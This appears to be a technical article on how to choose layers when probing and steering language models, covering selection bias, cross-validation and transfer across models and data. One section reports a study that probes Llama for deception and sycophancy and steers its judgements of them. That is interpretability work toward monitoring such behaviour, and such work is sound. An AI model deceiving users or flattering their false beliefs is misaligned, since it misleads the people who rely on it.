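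For example, suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 4 on questions where "yes" fits the trait and 1 on questions where "no" does. The probability of the fitting answer is then 98% on the first group and 27% on the second, an average of about 63%. Subtracting 2.5 from the difference on every question brings the probability to 82% on both groups. The model has only lost a bias towards "yes", but the higher average looks like a large gain in the trait. Nguyen and colleagues could check for this by reporting the two groups separately.

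### How geometric rules compare with testing the layers

A figure in the TopoSteer paper shows why the choice of layer matters. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward conscientiousness helped at layer 15 and had little effect at early layers. At some other layers, it made the model less likely to give the conscientious answer than it was without steering.

The closest comparison with a full sweep uses a version of Nelwan and Wicaksono's method that tested every layer on 200 labelled questions per task. Averaged over one, two and three layers, this version reached 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer's standard score. Part of that lead may come from choosing layers separately for each question, which an ordinary sweep doesn't do. TopoSteer's variant with differences of length 1 averaged 81.5%, but again mainly because of Qwen2.5-3B.

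Testing the layers for all six tasks took an average of 15.9 minutes per model, and TopoSteer took 8.4. Saving 7.5 minutes hardly justifies accepting a worse layer. A geometric rule is more attractive when labels are unavailable or when every test requires long texts and a judge to score them.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched over many other geometric scores, ways of measuring distance and numbers of layers, and kept the combination that did best on the test questions for each model and task. The winner matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of the 30 pairs of model and task, and the average gain over all 30 was 4.0 points. Choosing winners on the test questions inflates this gain, but the result suggests that better sets of layers existed, although no single score found them consistently.

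### Running a sweep for steering

The amount of compute a steering sweep needs depends mostly on the outcome it measures. If the outcome is the probability of one token, testing 100 prompts at 32 layers takes 3,200 short runs for each steering strength. If the outcome is free text, the model has to generate an answer in every run. The sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni required 16,800 texts for three emotions at two strengths.

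Testing every fourth layer first, and then the neighbours of the best ones, takes fewer runs than testing every layer. It makes sense to begin about a third of the way through the network, because in the sweeps above, the best layers for models that responded clearly to steering were between about 0.35 and 0.96 of the network's depth. The last layer is worth including only as a check, since a gain there may come from a shift towards one answer.

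The sweep should test each layer at several strengths, because a good layer can look bad if the steering vector is too weak or too strong. In Xu's tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma models did best with the vector at its natural size, and their answers deteriorated badly at 1.5 times that size. The instruction-tuned Qwen models were still improving at twice the natural size.

The measure also has to count damage to the text. Xu scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy, its fluency and whether it addressed the question, and combined the three with a harmonic mean. An answer with scores of 5, 1 and 5 gets

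$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{5}} = 2.1,$$

although its ordinary average is 3.7. This prevents a layer from winning by producing many analogies in unreadable text. As a control, one can add random vectors of the same length at each layer. In Gemma-2-9B they left the score at 3.2, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.9.

The apparent size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Qwen2.5-Omni was steered at four layers, joy increased by 54.9 points according to the emotion classifier on 30 prompts, but by 24.6 points according to GPT-5.5, an independent judge, on 150 prompts. If a judge is more sensitive to some kinds of change than to others, it could also change which layer looks best, so the few leading layers are worth scoring with a second judge.

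Steering several layers at once may work better than steering the best one, but the results are mixed. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of layers. For joy, 8 of the pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects, but for sadness, 6 of the pairs did worse than the best single layer. In the TopoSteer experiments, steering two layers instead of one improved the average result under every rule, but adding a third lowered it under four of the five rules. A reasonable approach is to find the best single layer, test it together with a few others, and keep a second layer only if it improves the result at the same total strength.

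## Whether the winning layer holds up on new data

In a layer sweep, whether for reading or steering, the researcher picks the layer with the highest of several dozen scores. Each score is an estimate from a limited test set, so the highest is likely to be high partly by luck. On new data, the chosen layer will tend to do worse than it did in the sweep, and another layer may do better.

### How much luck adds to the best score

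Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would be right 85% of the time in the long run. A researcher tests all 32 probes on 200 texts. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would therefore appear to reach about 90%, which is 5 points too good, even though no layer is better than any other.

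In practice the errors are correlated, because all the probes face the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar states. A misleading text tends to fool the probes at many layers at once, which lowers the whole curve without favouring any one layer. If the errors of every two layers have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess of the best layer is

$$2.07 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}.$$

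With $\rho = 0.9$ it falls from 5.2 points to 1.7.

The choice of winning layer is still unreliable, because similar layers also have similar true accuracies. With $\rho = 0.9$, one of two layers is right and the other wrong on only about 5 of the 200 texts, and those texts decide which layer ranks higher. If one layer had a true accuracy of 86% and the other 31 had 85%, the better layer would come first only about 24% of the time, and two sweeps on separate sets of 200 texts would pick the same layer about 7% of the time.

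The inflation from choosing a layer by its test accuracy can be small in language models. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter from 16 models. For each test fold, they chose the layer using the other folds. The highest accuracy among all probed layers was only 0.001 to 0.019 above the accuracy of layers chosen this way, depending on the task. Having 800 examples per task and probing only 12 layers per model both help keep the inflation low.

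*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar check on models of brain recordings and found a much larger effect. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, the intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the model's output, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output. A real advantage remained in 11 cases. Claims that some intermediate layer beats the last one are especially open to this bias because they compare the best of many scores with a single score.

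### Choosing on some examples and reporting on others

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. When there is plenty of data, it can be split into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and one for the final test. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, follows this design. It also warns that its statistics for the selected layer are not adjusted for having picked the best of many layers.

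Examples that share content should stay in the same set. In *PRISM*, each model's 2,560 validation responses came from only 16 scenarios. If a probe tends to get all the responses from a scenario right or all of them wrong, the evidence for choosing a layer is closer to what 16 independent examples would provide than 2,560. Acharya and colleagues kept all examples about the same word in one fold for a similar reason.

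When data are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a probe on the last token of a programming task could predict if Qwen3-4B's code would pass the task's tests. Di Cicco split the 444 tasks at random 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, Di Cicco used five-fold cross-validation within the training part to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, then refitted the probe on the whole training part and scored it once on the test part.

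The AUROCs below come from a separate sweep of each layer:

| Layer | Times chosen in 50 splits | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

The average test AUROC of 0.881 measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not layer 30 alone. The choice was unstable, but this barely affected the score because the layers performed almost equally well. A bigger concern is that Di Cicco recorded only the last eight of the model's 36 layers, citing Alain and Bengio's results on image classifiers. The highest scores were near the start of that range, so an earlier, unrecorded layer may well be better.

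*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested and ordinary cross-validation in two language models and reports negligible bias. However, the search it describes was over the number of dimensions the classifier used, so the result provides little evidence about choosing a layer.

Bootstrapping shows how stable the choice of layer is. The researcher draws a new sample of the validation texts with replacement, scores every layer on that sample, records the winner, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The more often one layer wins, the more stable the choice. The differences in score from the best layer show which layers are practically tied with it, and reporting all of these is more informative than naming one layer.

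In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained probes to recognise correct medical answers. They tested every second layer of four models. A median of eight layers, about half of those tested, had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's.

Two layers can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, though. Suppose they score 85% and 82% on the same 200 texts. Each interval extends about 5 points either way, so the two overlap widely. But if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.1 points, and the 3-point gap is good evidence that the first layer is better. Researchers should therefore compute the interval for the difference. Under the same assumptions, a one-point gap would need about 1,000 texts to reach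 two standard errors.

A layer can also win by luck because of the random seed used to train its probe. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one seed to shortlist layers, seven others to choose among them, and three more to evaluate the winner on a separate test split. The test result was lower than the validation result in nine of 12 models, as one would expect from mild selection bias. Replacing the winner with any other layer in the top three changed each model's result by at most 0.015.

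The same statistics apply to choosing several layers. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a team of AI agents first went wrong. They ranked the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B by cross-validation on training data and kept the best layer from each of eight depth bands, which prevents near-identical neighbours from filling the list. Their method ranked the right step first in 41.6% of test runs, compared with 38.8% when they took the eight highest-ranked layers regardless of depth, a difference of five runs out of 182. Their reported error margins cover variation between training seeds but not the variation that comes from which runs were in the test set.

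### A recent study of safety-relevant behaviours

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio chose layers without using the test data. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreement with a user's false belief). For each behaviour, they scored all 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

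They chose the steering layers separately. At each layer, they added the difference between the two class means to the states of transcripts without the behaviour, and measured how far this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the behaviour was present. They then picked the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Layer for reading | AUROC in cross-validation | Layers for steering | Best AUROC on the hardest new dataset |
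|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 | 0.879 |

For two of the three behaviours, the layer for reading was nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block, so using one layer for both reading and steering would have been a mistake.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable later, since deception's best layer is the earliest. But the AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and reached exactly 1.000 only at layers 12 and 13. The best layer therefore beat the others in that range by at most 0.004, and layer 20 would have worked almost as well.

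Such a plateau is also little help in predicting which layer will work best on new data. The deception training data were so easy that probes on many layers were nearly perfect, yet the best probe scored only 0.706 on dialogues in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. To find the layer that transfers best, researchers would need validation data that differ from the training data and are kept separate from the final tests.

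### Whether the choice carries over to another model

Evidence that the best layer varies between models goes back to early encoders. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) probed seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. They expected a word's part of speech to peak in a later layer when it was not the word's most frequent one, and a word's grammatical grandparent to peak later than its parent, the word it directly depends on.

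These are the layers with the highest accuracy:

| Language | Most frequent part of speech | Less frequent part of speech | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| German | 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| English | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Finnish | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Swedish | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Turkish | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For less frequent parts of speech, the best layer ranged from 4 to 11. The expected order held in all seven models for parts of speech, but in only three for parents and grandparents.

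Even the first result depended on the measure. Kunz and Kuhlmann also computed what each layer adds to the one before it:

$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $[h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]$ is the two states joined into one vector. By this measure, less frequent parts of speech never peaked later than the most frequent ones, and the largest gain came within the first four layers for every task and model. They concluded that the orderings were not robust. The models differed in language and training data, so the study cannot show which difference moved the peaks.

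Newer language models from the same family tend to have their best layer at a similar relative depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine models on 24 text classification tasks. The best layer was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best depth in one Qwen3 model is therefore a reasonable first guess for another, but less so for a Llama model.

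### Whether the choice carries over to other data

The best layer can also change within one model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports results for social bias probes on GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On one easy kind of data, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, so the choice hardly mattered. On mixed data, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points and was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type.

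The rule for choosing a layer can change how robust a probe seems. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on new questions, each written in that style and in three others. They picked the best layer for each style using the test data, and the AUROC was on average 0.095 lower in the other three styles than in the textbook style. A deployed detector usually has to use one layer for all styles. If it used the layer that did best on the textbook style, the drop would be at least as large.

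When Mishra and colleagues tested a probe on questions from other exams without changing its weights or layer, its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one set and 0.21 on another. This doesn't show whether the choice of layer caused the drop, because they did not retrain the probe or try it at other layers.

The most direct evidence on why deep layers decline comes from image models. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 image datasets. Deep layers did worse on images that seemed further from the model's training data. When they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. They concluded that the main cause of the decline is distribution shift, the difference between the training data and the new data, whereas Skean and colleagues had attributed it to the training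 objective.

The fine-tuning comparison is not conclusive because fine-tuning trains the last layers to separate the same classes that the probe predicts. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran a better test in the later study. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. Averaged over 15 vision models, the best layer became shallower as the corruption increased. These results on distribution shift cover only images, so unfamiliar text may not have the same effect on language models.

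### Token position, pooling, module and numbering

An early layer can be enough at one token position while a late one is better at another, so two studies of the same property in the same model can disagree because they probe different positions. Acharya and colleagues measured how much better a probe could predict a word's last letter than a classifier using facts such as the word's length. At the word's own final token, about 73% of that advantage was already present in the token embedding, before the first layer. At the end of a question about the last letter, probe accuracy had a small peak at about 10% of the model's depth and rose again in the second half, much more so in larger models.

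A probe's performance also depends on how it pools a text's tokens. Bajwa and Poesio tested difference-in-means probes on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. For sycophancy, the AUROC was 0.976 using the last token and 0.928 averaging over tokens. For high stakes, averaging did better (0.962 against 0.885). The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final word, while evidence of high stakes was spread over the text. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using averaging for every behaviour, so the last-token probes might have done better at another layer.

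Most sweeps read the residual stream after each layer, but one can also read the vectors inside a layer. These are the average gains over the last layer's output in the nine language models tested by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues:

| Vector read by the probe | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% depth | 0.5 |
| Normalised input to the feed-forward network at 60% depth | 2.4 |
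| Best layer and vector for each model, chosen on test scores | 2.9 |

The normalised input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream partway through the layer, so it is unlikely to contain much new information. It may do better because normalisation puts all tokens on a similar scale before the researchers average them, which prevents a few very long vectors from dominating. The researchers chose this vector and depth after seeing the scores on the same tasks, so the gain of 2.4 points may be slightly too high. But the gain was at least 2.0 points in every model, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

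For images, the two studies differ on which layer to use when reading the activations inside the feed-forward network. The first found that under strong distribution shift, these activations worked best in intermediate layers, and performance dropped sharply near the end of the network. The second recommends the last layer. Part of the difference may arise because the first study used the special token that summarises an image, while the second averaged over the image's patches.

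Some disagreements come only from how layers are numbered. Odonnat and colleagues count from 0, so 60% depth in a 36-layer model is layer 21, which is the 22nd layer. Di Cicco's layer 36 is the last of 36, so that count starts from 1. Some software also stores the token embeddings as entry 0, which makes entry 21 the output of the 21st layer. Being off by one layer may matter little if the probe is retrained, but a probe trained on one layer's states can fail when applied to the next layer's. Papers should therefore give the total number of layers and define layer 0.

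### Using one layer to compare several methods

The choice of layer can also favor one method over another in a comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. The main experiments on Gemma-2-9B used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary methods did best there. Adding the autoencoder probes to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent benefit.

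In a discussion of the authors' blog post about the paper, a reader objected to using the same layer for all tasks. If the model represents a concept with a few clear features at some other layer, an autoencoder probe limited to a small number of features would lose much of its accuracy at layer 20, while an ordinary probe could compensate by combining many weak signals. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but expected the effect to be small.

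The choice of layer can change which method wins. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 at layer 20 and 0.88 at layer 14, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.87 at layer 20 and 0.91 at layer 14. The ordinary probe wins by 0.03 at layer 20, but the autoencoder probe wins by 0.01 if each method uses its best layer. The reader proposed testing every method at a range of layers, which would show how often this happens.

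The layer would have to be chosen on validation data, since a method with more layers or settings to try has more chances of a lucky score. Such scores nearly misled Subhash and Josh, as they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the two researchers took the highest test score. When they chose the method by its validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the wins were probably luck.

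Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge a similar bias in their own study, because they used difference-in-means directions to choose the layers for both reading and steering. This choice favours difference-in-means, so it strengthens their finding that logistic regression was the best detector of deception and high stakes on new kinds of data. It also weakens their finding that difference-in-means directions steered these two behaviours best.

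Another safeguard is to compare methods over many layers. *The Reference Matters* (2026) compares two methods that predict a property of a neural network from the weights of one layer. It reports how often each method wins over the middle 70% of layers, and its median and lowest accuracy there. One method had the higher median and minimum on all four architectures, so its advantage did not depend on a favourable choice of layer.
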